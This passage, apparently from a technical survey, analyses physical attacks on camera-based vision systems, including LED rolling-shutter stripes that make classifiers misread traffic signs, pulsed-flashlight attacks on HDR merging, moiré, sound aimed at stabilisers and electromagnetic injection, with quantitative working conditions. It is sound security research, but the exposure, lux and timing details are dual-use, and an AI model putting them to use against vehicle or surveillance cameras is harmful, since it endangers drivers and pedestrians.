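All of the driving results are for a stop sign. The researchers tested other signs with a stationary camera 16 metres away. GhostStripe1 made the classifier misread these shares of frames:

| Sign | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 89.8% | 81.9% |
| Yield | 54.8% | 0% |
| Speed limit 30 km/h | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| Speed limit 80 km/h | 75.0% | 70.8% |

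The black-box attack never worked well on the yield sign, probably because the sign's upside-down triangle looks unlike the others. GhostStripe2 could get the sign misclassified as "priority road" in 97.3% of frames with white-box access, but in only 10.1% with black-box access.

The black-box method has fewer patterns to choose from than the white-box method, which can set the light separately for each row. The black-box search works well only with a small number of unknowns, so the researchers limited each colour to between five and ten stripes of equal height.

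This restriction also affected other signs. With white-box access, GhostStripe2 caused an 80 km/h sign to be classified as "stop" in 99.6% of frames and as "no vehicles" in 74.6%. With black-box access, these rates fell to 10.9% and 0%. The paper lists only target classes that conflict with the sign's real meaning and that the white-box attack produced in more than 60% of frames, so many other classes were presumably harder to produce.

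### The journal version

*Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues), a longer version published in *ACM Transactions on Sensor Networks* in October 2025, reports the same driving results and adds several experiments. It includes a software defence called GhostBuster and tests the attack when the attacker has the wrong classifier, or when the car's software checks for unstable outputs.

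For the first of these tests, they gave the sign images from the drives to a different network, based on ResNet, that hadn't been used to prepare the attack. Both versions of GhostStripe misled it less often. GhostStripe2's success rate fell more than GhostStripe1's, probably because its signal suited a single target and a narrow range of offsets. Precise timing therefore helps less when the attacker doesn't have the victim's classifier.

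When the researchers optimised the attack for the ResNet classifier in the laboratory, the white-box version made the classifier label a stop sign as "priority road" in every frame. The black-box version never did, although it had succeeded in 98.9% of frames with the original classifier. The yield sign was again difficult to attack, and GhostStripe1 made the classifier misclassify it in 27.3% of frames with white-box access and in none with black-box access.

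The researchers also built an alarm that goes off when the entropy of the classifier's outputs exceeds a threshold. An attack went undetected only if the entropy stayed below the threshold throughout the run. At a false alarm rate of about 0.2%, 73.3% of GhostStripe2 runs and 55.6% of GhostStripe1 runs went undetected. Lowering the threshold caught more attacks but raised more false alarms. About 30.3% of GhostStripe2 runs went undetected at a false alarm rate of 5.3%, as did 4% of GhostStripe1 runs at a rate of 15%. The alarm almost always caught the unsynchronised attack.

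These false alarm rates may be higher than a defender would see in practice. The researchers estimated them by simulating sequences of answers from the benchmark images that the classifier sometimes misread. On their own footage without the attack, the classifier made no mistakes, so its entropy was zero. An alarm calibrated on real driving footage might use a stricter threshold without raising many false alarms.

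Another experiment used a stationary camera to compare a matte stop sign with a reflective one. GhostStripe2 worked about equally well on both in dim surroundings, but in brighter light its success fell more with distance on the reflective sign. The researchers suggest that a reflective surface sends a distant camera less of the LED's light and more of the ambient light.

GhostStripe2 also worked on a second camera, the Arducam AR1820HS, which was tested only in the laboratory. It worked less well with shorter focal lengths, because the sign then covered fewer rows of the image. Since GhostStripe2 takes its timing from the camera under attack, this experiment does not show that an attack prepared for one camera works on another.

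Finally, they tried to make the YOLOv5s detector miss the stop sign, but only in simulation, with white-box access to the detector and the phase already matched. This attack succeeded less often than the one on the classifier and needed shorter exposures and distances.

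## Attacks on exposure merging, colour filters and stabilisers

A rolling shutter gives a clean picture only if the light stays constant while the camera steps through the rows. Other parts of a camera depend on similar conditions. Temporal HDR, which merges several exposures into one image, works properly only if the light doesn't change between exposures. Colour filters work properly only if the scene contains no detail as fine as the pixels, and an image stabiliser only if its motion sensors measure the camera's movement correctly. An attacker can violate these conditions with pulsed light, fine patterns or sound, without touching the camera.

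### Merging exposures of different length

A single exposure often can't record both a bright sky and a shaded street, because an exposure long enough for the shade saturates the sky. With temporal HDR (high dynamic range), the camera takes a short exposure for the bright areas and one or more longer ones for the dark areas, then combines them. The lengths can differ greatly; Domeke and colleagues cite sensors with exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds.

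Let $E$ be the brightness of the scene at one pixel and $t_j$ the length of exposure $j$. In steady light, the raw value is $I_j=t_jE$, so dividing by the exposure time should give the same brightness for every exposure. The camera can then take a weighted average:

$$\hat E=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,I_j/t_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The weights $w_j$ are small for readings that are nearly black or saturated, because these contain little information.

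Light that changes between exposures makes the readings disagree. Camera engineers already knew about this problem because flickering LEDs can appear lit in one exposure and dark in the next. In a 2026 preprint, Domeke and colleagues describe FLASH, an attack that uses a pulsed flashlight pointed at the camera to cause this disagreement deliberately.

A calculation that isn't from the preprint shows how inconsistent the exposures can be. Suppose a light pulses briefly every 10 milliseconds, and each pulse adds an amount $q$ to any exposure that includes it.

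| Exposure | Pulses it includes | Added brightness after dividing by exposure time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 5 | $0.10q$ |
| 6.25 ms | 1 in about 62% of cases, otherwise 0 | $0.16q$ or 0 |
| 0.8 ms | 1 in about 8% of cases, otherwise 0 | $1.25q$ or 0 |

In most frames, the long exposure records the flashlight and the short one misses it. In about one in twelve frames, the short exposure includes a pulse, which makes the flashlight appear more than twelve times as bright as its average.

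The attacker doesn't have to synchronise the pulses with the camera, because the exposures receive unequal shares of the light at almost any phase offset. The attacker needs only a clear line of sight, not access to the camera or the vision model. The attack doesn't apply to sensors that capture the whole brightness range at once, for example with a large and a small photodiode in each pixel.

### How added light can darken the picture

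The pulses only add light, so a darker picture is a surprising result. Domeke and colleagues offer several explanations. In one of them, the merged brightness comes out too high. If exposure $k$ receives additional light equivalent to a brightness of $E_f$, the estimate becomes

$$\hat E'=\hat E+\frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j}\,E_f.$$

Tone mapping, which compresses the merged image into the range that a normal picture can hold, then darkens the image as if the scene were brighter than it is. This explanation works best if the glare is uneven. If the glare is concentrated around the flashlight, the camera has to darken everything else to fit it in. Glare spread evenly over the picture would mainly reduce contrast, because darkening would bring the average brightness back to about normal.

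Saturation can darken the picture in another way. At night, the long exposure may be the only one that shows a dark object clearly. If the pulses saturate that exposure, the merging software discards it and uses the shorter exposures, in which the object is almost black.

Some cameras blend the exposures directly, without estimating the scene's brightness. They weight each pixel by its contrast, its colour saturation and how close it is to medium brightness. A pulse changes all three, so the blend can shift towards the wrong exposure and make an object harder to tell from its background.

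These explanations are based on standard published algorithms. Manufacturers keep their own merging methods private, so the researchers could not check which explanation, if any, applied to a particular camera. Auto-exposure could also be responsible, even in a camera that doesn't merge exposures. A bright pulse may cause the camera to shorten its next exposure, and if fewer pulses reach that exposure, the frame comes out too dark.

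### Seven cameras and their control lights

Domeke and colleagues tested eight camera platforms, seven of them indoors in dim light with the flashlight 2 metres away and pointed straight at the camera. They recorded each camera with no flashlight, with FLASH, and with two control lights. One control was a steady light with the same measured illumination at the camera as FLASH, and the other flashed at random frequencies. The controls matter because almost any bright lamp aimed at a camera will spoil the picture.

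The researchers compared the average brightness of each FLASH frame with that of the matching control frame. They counted a frame as severely darkened if it was at least 50% darker, and as extremely darkened if it was at least 80% darker.

| Camera | Median change from steady light | Extremely darkened, compared with steady light | Median change from random flashing | Extremely darkened, compared with random flashing |
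|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | +213.9% | 50.0% | +10.4% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | −42.6% | 33.7% | −46.8% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | +317.6% | 0% | +162.3% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | +350.9% | 0% | +4.3% | 0% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | +159.1% | 0% | −6.8% | 0% |
| onn Indoor Camera | −4.6% | 0% | −5.2% | 0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (no HDR) | −41.5% | 1.0% | +269.4% | 6.3% |

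The iPhone's video apparently jumped between too dark and too bright. Half of the frames were extremely dark, but the median frame was much brighter than the control. With 1,299 frames, both figures can be right only if 649 frames were extremely dark and every other frame was at least three times as bright as its control.

All of these percentages compare FLASH with another light, so they don't show how much darker the scene became than it was before the attack. On the Wyze home security camera, the undisturbed scene had a median brightness of 11.2, presumably on a scale up to 255. Steady light raised it to 68.2 and random flashing to 81.5, while FLASH lowered it to 9.0. A frame 80% darker than the steady-light median would have a brightness of about 14, still slightly brighter than the undisturbed scene. The scene was nearly black before the attack, so "extreme darkening" on this camera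 mainly means that a flashlight pointed at the lens failed to brighten the picture, which is still unusual for a camera.

The Wyze medians are also hard to reconcile with the table. They fall from 68.2 to 9.0, a drop of 87%, but the median drop in the table is 42.6%. The medians may come from a short sample of the video.

The Wyze camera automatically turns on a spotlight and an infrared lamp when it can't see well. It did so in all 10 trials with FLASH, but in none of the 10 trials with steady light or the 10 with random flashing, so it reacted to the timing of the pulses as well as to the amount of light. However, the paper gives no count for the scene without a flashlight, which was almost as dark as under FLASH. It is therefore unclear whether FLASH triggered the lamps, or whether they came on as they normally would in the dark and stayed off in the control trials because the light was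 brighter.

Other cameras failed in different ways. The Raspberry Pi AI Camera and the Kodak mostly produced pictures that were too bright. The overall brightness of the onn camera's pictures hardly changed, but the target became 22% darker than under steady light, and its contrast with the background fell by 48.8%. Compared with random flashing, the Raspberry Pi Module 3's median frame was brighter, but 19.7% of its frames were severely darkened.

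The Raspberry Pi HQ Camera's results fit the HDR explanation least well. It took single exposures, yet 27.0% of its frames were severely darker than under steady light and 30.3% were severely darker than under random flashing. Domeke and colleagues conclude that strong pulsed light can also disturb cameras without HDR, but note that extreme darkening was much more common on the iPhone and the Wyze camera. Those cameras also differ from the HQ Camera in many other ways. Recording with the same camera with merging on and then off would be a better test, although many cameras don't offer that setting.

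The attack also weakened with distance. On the iPhone, the median increase in brightness over the undisturbed scene fell from 61 units at 2 metres to 13 units at 8 metres, and to 15 units when the flashlight pointed 30 degrees away from the camera. The iPhone's picture changed more with the light at half strength than at full strength, probably because the camera adjusted to the light. In the team's simulations, the attack lost most of its effect beyond about 10 metres and did little in daylight.

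### A driver-assistance camera in a parked car

The eighth platform was the comma 3X, a device with built-in cameras that runs the driver-assistance software openpilot. The researchers parked a car outdoors and placed the flashlight 3 metres in front of the camera, at the same height as in the indoor tests. They chose this position because the earlier tests suggested the attack would work well there.

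Openpilot displayed a green path when the road was clear. When the researchers placed an object in front of the car, the path turned red to show that it was blocked. Under FLASH, openpilot displayed no path. The researchers could not see what the software had detected or planned, so they don't claim to know why the path disappeared.

They also analysed the recorded video for each object. To measure how clearly the object stood out, they used the contrast-to-noise ratio,

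$$\frac{|\mu_T-\mu_B|}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_B^2}},$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_B$ are the average brightness of the target and the background, and $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much the brightness varies within each.

A traffic cone was the clearest case of darkening. The area around it became severely darker in 23 of 100 frames, and its contrast-to-noise ratio fell by up to 90.8%. But the cone's median brightness more than tripled, so most frames were too bright. A speed-limit sign in the same video never became darker. A pedestrian became brighter in every frame, and the median contrast-to-noise ratio roughly quadrupled, although glare and a dark band hid part of the road nearby.

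The dark band ran horizontally across the picture. A rolling shutter could leave such a band by recording the pulses in only some rows, so exposure merging may not fully explain this test's result.

The comparison recordings for the car had the flashlight off, and none used a steady light of the same strength. The experiment can't show whether the pulses mattered, because a steady light 3 metres from the camera might also have made the path disappear. Domeke and colleagues say their results show a degraded camera image but don't establish that object detection, planning or vehicle control failed. They didn't test a moving car or a system that could check the camera against radar or laser distance sensors.

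### Patterns too fine for the colour filters

Demosaicing, which fills in the missing colours at each pixel, works if colour and brightness change little over a few pixels. When a scene contains a regular pattern almost as fine as the pixel grid, the camera records moiré, broad coloured bands that aren't in the scene.

A black and white pattern can produce coloured bands because the red, green and blue pixels sample it at different places. In the Bayer mosaic, the red pixels in a row are two pixels apart. Suppose the lens projects fine vertical stripes onto the sensor, with $u$ stripe cycles per pixel. If $u$ is close to one half, each red pixel meets the stripes at almost the same point in their cycle as the last one did, and the red values change slowly across the picture, with a frequency of

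$$u_{red}=\left|u-\tfrac12\right|$$

cycles per pixel. At $u=0.48$, the stripes repeat about every 2 pixels, but the red values rise and fall only once every 50. The blue pixels lie one column further along and record the opposite half of each cycle, so blue is strongest where red is weakest. The result is a series of broad reddish and bluish bands on a surface that may look plain grey to a person.

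An attacker could try to shape such bands into a picture. *Moiré Injection Attack (MIA)*, which Qi Xia and Qian Chen presented at the ACSAC security conference in 2024, describes an attack based on this effect. According to its subtitle, as listed on RankDBLP, the attack exploits the colour filter array to inject a hidden traffic sign.

Small changes in position make moiré hard to control. If the camera in the example moves 2% further away, which is 20 centimetres at 10 metres, $u$ rises to about 0.49 and the bands become almost twice as wide. At about 4% further, the bands disappear. *Moiré Photo Restoration Using Multiresolution Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes how slight misalignment between a screen and a sensor can create large patterns that change dramatically as the camera moves. A car approaching a sign would pass through the right distance very quickly. Lens blur also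 weakens the effect, and a camera with a different focal length or pixel size would record different bands at the same distance.

*Moiré Attack (MA)* (2021) avoids the problem of position by simulating moiré in software and adding it to a digital image, in both targeted and untargeted versions. It starts from photographs of several kinds of screen, in which real moiré sometimes misled a classifier. Those photographs show that moiré can cause errors by accident, but adding a chosen pattern to a file is much easier than making a camera record it.

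### Attacks fitted to one image processor

Designers of image signal processors (ISPs) assume that the sensor's readings come from an ordinary scene, and they judge the output mainly by how it looks to people. Two ISPs can produce pictures that look equally good but differ in small details that affect a neural network's output.

*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021), by Phan, Mannan and Heide, which Domeke and colleagues list among attacks on image processing, concerns attacks specific to one ISP. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ stand for the processing in two cameras that use the same classifier $f$, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\eta$ such that

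$$f(P_A(x+\eta))=k\quad\text{and}\quad f(P_B(x+\eta))=f(P_B(x)).$$

The first camera's pictures then lead to the chosen wrong answer $k$, while the second camera's still lead to the original answer. This is possible in principle because one ISP may sharpen a detail that another removes as noise.

To find such a perturbation by gradient descent, the attacker has to calculate how a small change in the raw readings affects the finished picture. Manufacturers rarely publish enough detail for this, but an attacker with the same camera could train a neural network to imitate its ISP and calculate the gradients through the network. An ISP-specific attack is designed to fail on other cameras, so someone who checks the scene with a different camera may find nothing wrong.

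Domeke and colleagues also cite attacks on image scaling, the step that shrinks the picture for the model. Some scaling methods use only a few of the original pixels. If an attacker changes just those pixels, the full picture looks almost normal but the small one shows something else. The attack is much easier with a digital file than with a real scene because it requires control over individual pixels. Scaling methods that average all the pixels are harder to exploit this way.

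### Sound and the image stabiliser

Camera shake blurs a picture because the scene moves across the sensor during the exposure. An image stabiliser measures the shake with accelerometers and gyroscopes, then compensates by moving the lens, the sensor or the whole camera, or by shifting the image in software. If the measurements are wrong, the stabiliser can blur a picture that would otherwise have been sharp.

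*Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) used sound to produce false measurements in a camera's motion sensors. These sensors contain small masses that shift when the camera moves. Sound close to a mass's natural frequency makes it vibrate, so the sensor registers movement even though the camera is still. Earlier researchers had shown that an attacker can control these false readings fairly precisely.

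Ji and colleagues worked out what blur each false reading would produce. Let $f$ now be the focal length, $u$ the distance to the object and $T$ the exposure time. A false sideways acceleration $a$ smears the image in a straight line of length

$$L=\frac{f}{2u}\,aT^2,$$

and a false roll at an angular speed $\omega$ rotates it through an angle

$$\beta=\omega T.$$

A false acceleration towards or away from the scene makes the blur spread out from the centre.

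The formulas imply that a false rotation is often more useful to an attacker than a false acceleration. For example, if a camera has a 12 mm lens, pixels 3 micrometres wide and an exposure of 1/30 s, a false acceleration as strong as gravity would smear an object 10 metres away over only about 2 pixels. A false roll of 57 degrees a second would smear a point that is 500 pixels from the image centre over about 17 pixels. At an exposure of 1/1000 s, both kinds of blur would be smaller than a pixel. A stabiliser attack on this camera would therefore need a long exposure, whereas the finest rolling-shutter stripes need a short one.

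Blur can hide an object by removing its outline, but it can also change an outline or create a new one. In preliminary tests, Ji and colleagues applied ordinary photo-editing blur to driving images. With enough blur, the detector YOLOv3 missed a car it had previously found with a confidence of 0.997. Other blurs made it report a person, a boat or a car where there was nothing of interest, and mistake a real car for a bus or a person.

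For the full attack, the researchers used Bayesian optimisation to search for effective blurs, choosing each attempt based on the results of earlier ones. The search needs the detector's detections and confidence scores but not its internals. They report that the attack worked against four academic detectors and the one in Baidu's Apollo. A later journal version, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (2024), adds two lane-marking detectors.

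Although Ji and colleagues call the attack black-box, they assume the attacker can examine a camera of the same model to learn its focal length, exposure time and motion sensors. The sound must also be strong enough when it reaches the sensors. Ji and colleagues suggest using a speaker by the road, one attached to the vehicle, or one already inside it that the attacker has taken over. Attaching a speaker requires physical access and taking one over requires a computer intrusion, so an attacker who controls only the vehicle's surroundings could use only the roadside speaker.

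### Electromagnetic interference

A camera's wires and circuits can pick up radio waves, which add unwanted voltages to the electrical signals travelling from the sensor to the processor. The processor handles the altered signals as if they had come from the sensor unchanged, so an attacker who chooses the waves carefully can change the picture without sending any light into the lens.

The effect of interference depends on the type of sensor. CCD sensors output brightness as an analogue voltage, so interference can make individual pixels brighter or darker. Early attacks on CCD cameras produced clearly visible changes only in the dark. *GhostShot* (2025) aimed for finer control. Security Boulevard reports that the attack added greyscale and colour images to pictures taken in normal lighting, and that it worked on 15 commercial CCD cameras. A global shutter prevents rolling-shutter stripes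 but does not protect against interference that enters after the exposure.

Most CMOS sensors convert their readings to digital data and then send them to the processor row by row. Interference can destroy a row during this transfer. In the Bayer mosaic, rows of red and green pixels alternate with rows of green and blue ones, so if the processor doesn't detect the loss, it assigns the wrong colours to the rows that follow and treats green readings as red or blue. Sensors usually respond most strongly to green, and cameras amplify red and blue to compensate, so the affected part of the picture comes out too red and too blue. This would explain the purple stripes that *Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems* (2024) describes as a typical result.

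These stripes follow the rows, as rolling-shutter stripes do, but they depend on how well the camera's cables and circuits pick up the attacker's signal and how its processor handles missing data, rather than on exposure time. They can appear even in a completely dark scene.

Researchers know less about how this interference affects vision models than about how it distorts pictures. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect on models that interpret traffic scenes as poorly understood, and introduces a simulation framework to study it in different driving scenarios. Simulation lets researchers test many models without generating strong radio signals, but it can't show how easily an attacker could produce the same distortions in a particular camera.

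## How exposure and ambient light change an attack

Stripes on a lit scene mislead a model only if the lamp is bright compared with the ambient light and the exposure is short compared with the time the camera takes to read out one stripe. Auto-exposure makes it hard to meet both conditions. In bright surroundings, the camera shortens its exposure, which keeps the stripes sharp, but the ambient light makes them faint. In dim surroundings, the lamp stands out, but each row collects light for so long that neighbouring stripes blur together.

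### A limited working range

Köhler and colleagues describe auto-exposure with a simple formula. If $\alpha$ is the ambient light in lux and $K$ is the amount of light the camera needs for a usable picture, in lux-seconds, the exposure time is

$$t_e=\frac{K}{\alpha}.$$

The formula does not include gain. It was tested on a surveillance camera at sunset, on a cloudy day and on a sunny day, with $K = 0.25$ from the datasheet. Pictures taken at the calculated exposures had almost the same distribution of colours as pictures taken with auto-exposure.

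In the image equation, a lamp of maximum strength $\beta$ makes a fully lit row brighter than an unlit one by a fraction $\beta/\alpha$. The edge of a stripe spreads over $t_e/t_r$ rows, because that many rows are collecting light when the lamp switches. The values in the following example are invented. The camera has $K=1$ and a row time of 30 microseconds, and the lamp adds up to 500 lux.

| Ambient light | Exposure time | Rows in the edge of a stripe | Extra brightness of a fully lit row |
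|---|---|---|---|
| 250 lux | 1/250 s | 133 | 200% |
| 1,000 lux | 1/1000 s | 33 | 50% |
| 4,000 lux | 1/4000 s | 8 | 13% |
| 10,000 lux | 1/10,000 s | 3 | 5% |

Suppose the target is a traffic sign that covers $N=150$ rows, and the attack works only if an edge takes up at most a third of the sign and a lit row is at least 25% brighter than an unlit one. The ambient light then has to satisfy

$$\frac{3K}{N\,t_r}\;\le\;\alpha\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{0.25},$$

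which gives a range from about 670 to 2,000 lux. Doubling the lamp's strength would double the upper limit, but the lower limit depends only on the camera and on how large the sign looks. The 25% is not very demanding, since gamma correction reduces it to a difference of about 11% in pixel value.

Bright surroundings also help the attacker less than they appear to in the table. At every light level listed, brightness changes by at most 1.5% of the ambient level from one row to the next. The edge between lit and unlit rows is shorter in bright light only because the rows differ less in brightness.

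Gain can widen the range of ambient light in which the attack works. If a camera responds to dim light by amplifying the signal instead of lengthening its exposure, the stripes stay sharp while the lamp's share of the light grows.

### When the camera reacts to the attack light

Auto-exposure measures all the light that reaches the sensor, including the attacker's. If the lamp in the example is on half the time, it adds 250 lux on average. In 1,000 lux of ambient light, the camera would shorten its exposure from 1/1000 s to 1/1250 s, which sharpens the stripes slightly. A lamp that lights only a small sign may not change the exposure at all, because most cameras set it using a larger part of the picture.

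In 2015, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues measured how quickly a Mobileye driver-assistance camera adjusts to a sudden light (*Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*). They switched on a steady light in front of the camera and tracked how the distribution of dark and bright pixels changed. With a white LED 0.5 to 2 metres away, the picture began to recover after 0.4 to 1.7 seconds. With a red laser, it did not recover while the beam was on.

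At 30 frames a second, those recovery times span 11 to 50 frames. If a lamp switches on as a car approaches, the camera could therefore use one exposure time in the first second and another afterwards. However, the experiment used steady light, and a camera might react differently to flicker.

The same researchers also showed that ambient light easily weakens an attack. With the white LED 1 metre away, they compared the pixel distributions with the LED off and fully on. In the dark, the correlation between the two was 0.12, meaning the picture had changed almost completely. In a room lit to 250 lux, which is dimmer than many offices, the correlation was 0.78.

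Köhler and colleagues report that most of their laser settings did not trigger auto-exposure or autofocus, but say that some cameras may react, which would change the stripes.

### The coffee mug under different exposures

Sayles and colleagues photographed their coffee mug at several common exposure settings. At 1/750 s and shorter, the classifier gave the target label in about 94% of cases, with an average confidence of 67%. Success fell at longer exposures, and the attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 s. At 1/250 s, the edge of a stripe spreads over about 33 of the 252 rows in the downscaled picture, so the lamp can produce only a few broad, soft bands.

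The 94% rate is higher than the rates from the test with many angles and distances, which were 84% at 1/2000 s and 72% at 1/750 s, probably because the exposure test varied the viewpoint less. The gap between 84% and 72% is larger than chance would easily explain, so an exposure of 1/750 s may already make the attack less successful when the camera moves around.

To test the effect of ambient light, the researchers kept the exposure at 1/2000 s and varied the LEDs' output relative to the ambient light. The attack worked better as the LEDs' share of the light grew. They used a different signal for each light level because the optimisation had not converged when they tried to find one signal for widely varying light.

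The image equation may explain why it did not converge. The same signal might make a lit row 50% brighter in one room and 5% brighter in another, so the classifier receives two very different images. The researchers suggest that the attacker could attach a light meter to the lamp and use its reading to choose the signal.

Each of the two sweeps changes only one condition, but on a camera with auto-exposure, the exposure time changes with the ambient light. Dimming the room raises the lamp's share of the light, which helps the attack, but it also makes the camera lengthen its exposure, which weakens the attack. The sweeps don't show which effect would be larger.

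### Why longer exposures helped the laser

When Köhler and colleagues raised the exposure from 32 to 200 microseconds, their laser stripes hid more objects from the detectors. The results for the mug, which seem to contradict this, come from longer exposures. The shortest that Sayles and colleagues describe is 1/2000 s, or 500 microseconds, and their attack failed only beyond 4,000 microseconds.

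The laser's fastest setting was 750 flashes a second, so one cycle covered 72 rows of the surveillance camera. The edge of a stripe spreads over about 2 rows at an exposure of 32 microseconds and about 11 rows at 200 microseconds. Both are small compared with 72, and the longer exposure still keeps 96% of the contrast of a 750 Hz sine wave. If the flash lasts longer than the exposure, a fully lit row also receives about six times as much light at 200 microseconds as at 32. Raising the exposure in this range therefore makes the stripes much stronger with very little loss of sharpness.

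At an exposure of 1/750 s, the 750 Hz stripes would disappear because every row would collect light for exactly one cycle. The mug attack still worked at that exposure because its signal also contained slower changes.

The attacks also use the stripes differently. The light on the mug had to form a particular pattern that the classifier labeled "perfume", and blurring can destroy it. The laser only had to cover or break up whatever objects were in the picture, so extra light helped wherever it fell.

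The method captures the main effect of ambient light even though the laser stripes were added to ordinary video afterwards. In bright surroundings, auto-exposure shortens the exposure to keep the scene about equally bright in the picture, so the laser appears dimmer. The simulation reproduced this effect because stripes recorded at short exposures were dimmer, but the video frames they were added to were not.

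Longer exposures help the attack only up to a point. Köhler and colleagues warn that in dim light the exposure becomes so long that even a very short flash covers a large share of the rows, making fine stripes impossible. They give no hiding rates for exposures above 200 microseconds, so the exposure at which the laser works best is unknown.

### The traffic sign under studio lamps

Guo and colleagues could not control the light outdoors, so they repeated parts of the GhostStripe experiment in a one-tenth-scale laboratory model of a road. The camera was stationary, and they used GhostStripe2, the version that takes its timing from the camera.

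At exposures of 1/750 s and shorter, the classifier usually gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen at all the distances tested. At 1/500 s, it did so only when the sign was closer than the equivalent of 17.5 metres. At 1/250 s, it never gave the chosen answer, although it made other mistakes at short distances.

Distance matters because a sign looks smaller from farther away, so the camera scans it in less time. If the sign is the size assumed in the earlier example of an approaching car, an exposure of 1/500 s at 17.5 metres lasts about 39% of the time the camera takes to scan the sign. An exposure of 1/250 s at 10 metres lasts about 44% of the scan time, and the targeted attack failed there. These results suggest a limit of around 40% for this classifier and target, but they cover only two conditions.

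In tests, attacks prepared for one exposure still worked at moderately different exposures, as long as the actual exposure stayed below about 1/500 s.

They argue that this requirement is no obstacle, because cameras on vehicles usually need exposures below 1/500 s to avoid motion blur. They support this with a general guide to photography, not with measurements from cars. But Domeke and colleagues note that designers have lengthened the exposures of vehicle cameras so that they do not miss flickering LEDs.

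To test ambient light, Guo and colleagues lit the model road with two studio lamps similar in colour to sunlight and measured the light on the sign. The attack became less effective as the lamps got brighter. The mug experiment showed the same trend with a different camera and classifier. This result supports the prediction that ambient light drowns out the attacker's light.

### Mains lighting as a second signal

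The equation so far assumes steady ambient light, but the light in many rooms flickers. *Hypertemporal Imaging of NYC Grid Dynamics* (2016) reports that most lamps on a 60 Hz grid flicker 120 times a second, including incandescent, halogen, some fluorescent and some LED lamps. On a 50 Hz grid, the rate is 100 times a second. People rarely notice this flicker, but a rolling shutter records it as bands.

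If the ambient light varies by a fraction $m$ around its average, the image becomes

$$i(x,y)=I_{amb}(x,y)\,\bigl(1+m\,s(y)\bigr)+I_{sig}(x,y)\,g(y),$$

where $s(y)$ is the mains flicker averaged over the exposure of row $y$. The attacker controls $g(y)$ but not $s(y)$. On the phone that photographed the mug, one cycle of 100 Hz flicker covers about 1,000 of the 3,024 rows, so the mains bands are much broader than most of the attacker's stripes. They change how strongly the lamp stands out from one part of the picture to another.

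The short exposures that favour the attacker also preserve mains flicker. At 1/2000 s, more than 99% of the contrast of 100 Hz flicker survives, and at 1/250 s about 76% does. *VDFP* (2026), a paper on removing flicker bands from videos of screens, observes that shorter exposures usually make the bands worse.

An exposure of exactly 1/100 s removes 100 Hz flicker, and many indoor cameras have an anti-flicker setting that uses this exposure or a multiple of it. The setting is meant to improve picture quality, but 1/100 s is also much longer than the exposure at which the attacks on the mug and the sign failed.

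The mains bands may move between frames, depending on the frame rate. At 25 frames a second under 100 Hz flicker, the light completes four cycles per frame, so the bands stay still. At 30 frames a second, it completes three and a third, so the bands shift each frame and return to the same position every third frame. *Frame Rate, Not the Grid* (2026), which examines attempts to identify a video's electricity grid from its flicker, notes that 120 Hz flicker also matches rates of 24 and 30 frames a second in this way.

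The attacker can't easily cancel this second signal. According to the New York study, the grid keeps its frequency within about 0.02 Hz, but the phase differs from lamp to lamp with the local network and load. Sayles and colleagues propose adding mains flicker to the simulation and optimising the attack signal for its average success over many phases, but they did not test this. The attack signal already has to work at every phase offset between lamp and camera, so also making it work across flicker phases would probably lower its success.

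### Daylight and dim rooms

Guo and colleagues drove towards a stop sign between 9 am and 5 pm and showed that GhostStripe can work outdoors by day. Their drives are the best measured evidence for a lit-scene stripe attack in daylight. They report "partly cloudy" weather, which covers a wide range of conditions because the light on a sign can drop several-fold when the sun goes behind a cloud.

The researchers expect the attack to struggle when direct sunlight, which they put at more than 100,000 lux, falls on the sign, and suggest that an attacker would avoid such places and times. They also expect brighter LEDs to help in strong light. Both expectations fit the laboratory trend, but the researchers measured neither. Under the 25% rule in the earlier example, a lamp used in 100,000 lux of sunlight would have to add 25,000 lux to the sign, fifty times as much as the example lamp, and would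 be hard to pass off as ordinary lighting.

The "sunny day" laser results are weaker evidence about full sun than the label suggests. The auto-exposure formula matches the surveillance camera's 32-microsecond exposure to about 7,800 lux, but Köhler and colleagues give more than 30,000 lux for a clear midday. At 30,000 lux, the formula gives an exposure of about 8 microseconds, so each row would collect a quarter as much laser light. The researchers acknowledge that short flashes from a weak laser might not register in bright surroundings.

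Sayles and colleagues expect attackers to use their method in low light or controlled indoor lighting, for example with a compromised bulb in a home. Low light would help the lamp stand out, as it does for FLASH. In simulations at 4 metres, FLASH darkened the picture by 15% to 80% at night, depending on the flashlight's power, but changed it by less than 4% by day. However, a stripe attack also needs a short exposure, and whether a dim room allows one depends on the camera. At 200 lux, the formula gives an exposure of 1/800 s for the surveillance camera, which is short enough for the mug attack, but 1/200 s for the camera in the example, which is too long.

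## Why an attack tuned for one camera fails on another

An attacker controls only the light signal. Each camera turns that signal into stripes according to its own timing, exposure and colour processing, and the vision software changes the picture again before the model receives it. A signal that makes a model misread one camera's pictures may therefore produce harmless stripes in another's.

### Three meanings of transfer

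Suppose an attacker prepares a signal for camera A, and camera B then records the same scene under the same light. As before, $g(y)$ is the share of the signal that row $y$ collects. "The attack transfers" could mean any of three things:

| Claim | Condition | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes appear on camera B | $g_B(y)$ varies from row to row | One picture with visible stripes |
| The same stripes appear | $g_B(y)\approx g_A(y)$ once both pictures have the same height | A row-by-row comparison of the two cameras' pictures |
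| The model makes the same mistake | The same model gives the same wrong answer for both cameras | The model's answers for many pictures from camera B, with and without the attack |

Köhler and colleagues produced stripes on seven cameras, which shows that the effect is common, but not that the cameras recorded matching patterns or that a model made matching errors. Even identical stripes may not cause the same mistake, because camera B may show the object at a different size or in different colours. Different stripes can also lead to the same mistake, and an untargeted attack succeeds on camera B if the model makes any mistake.

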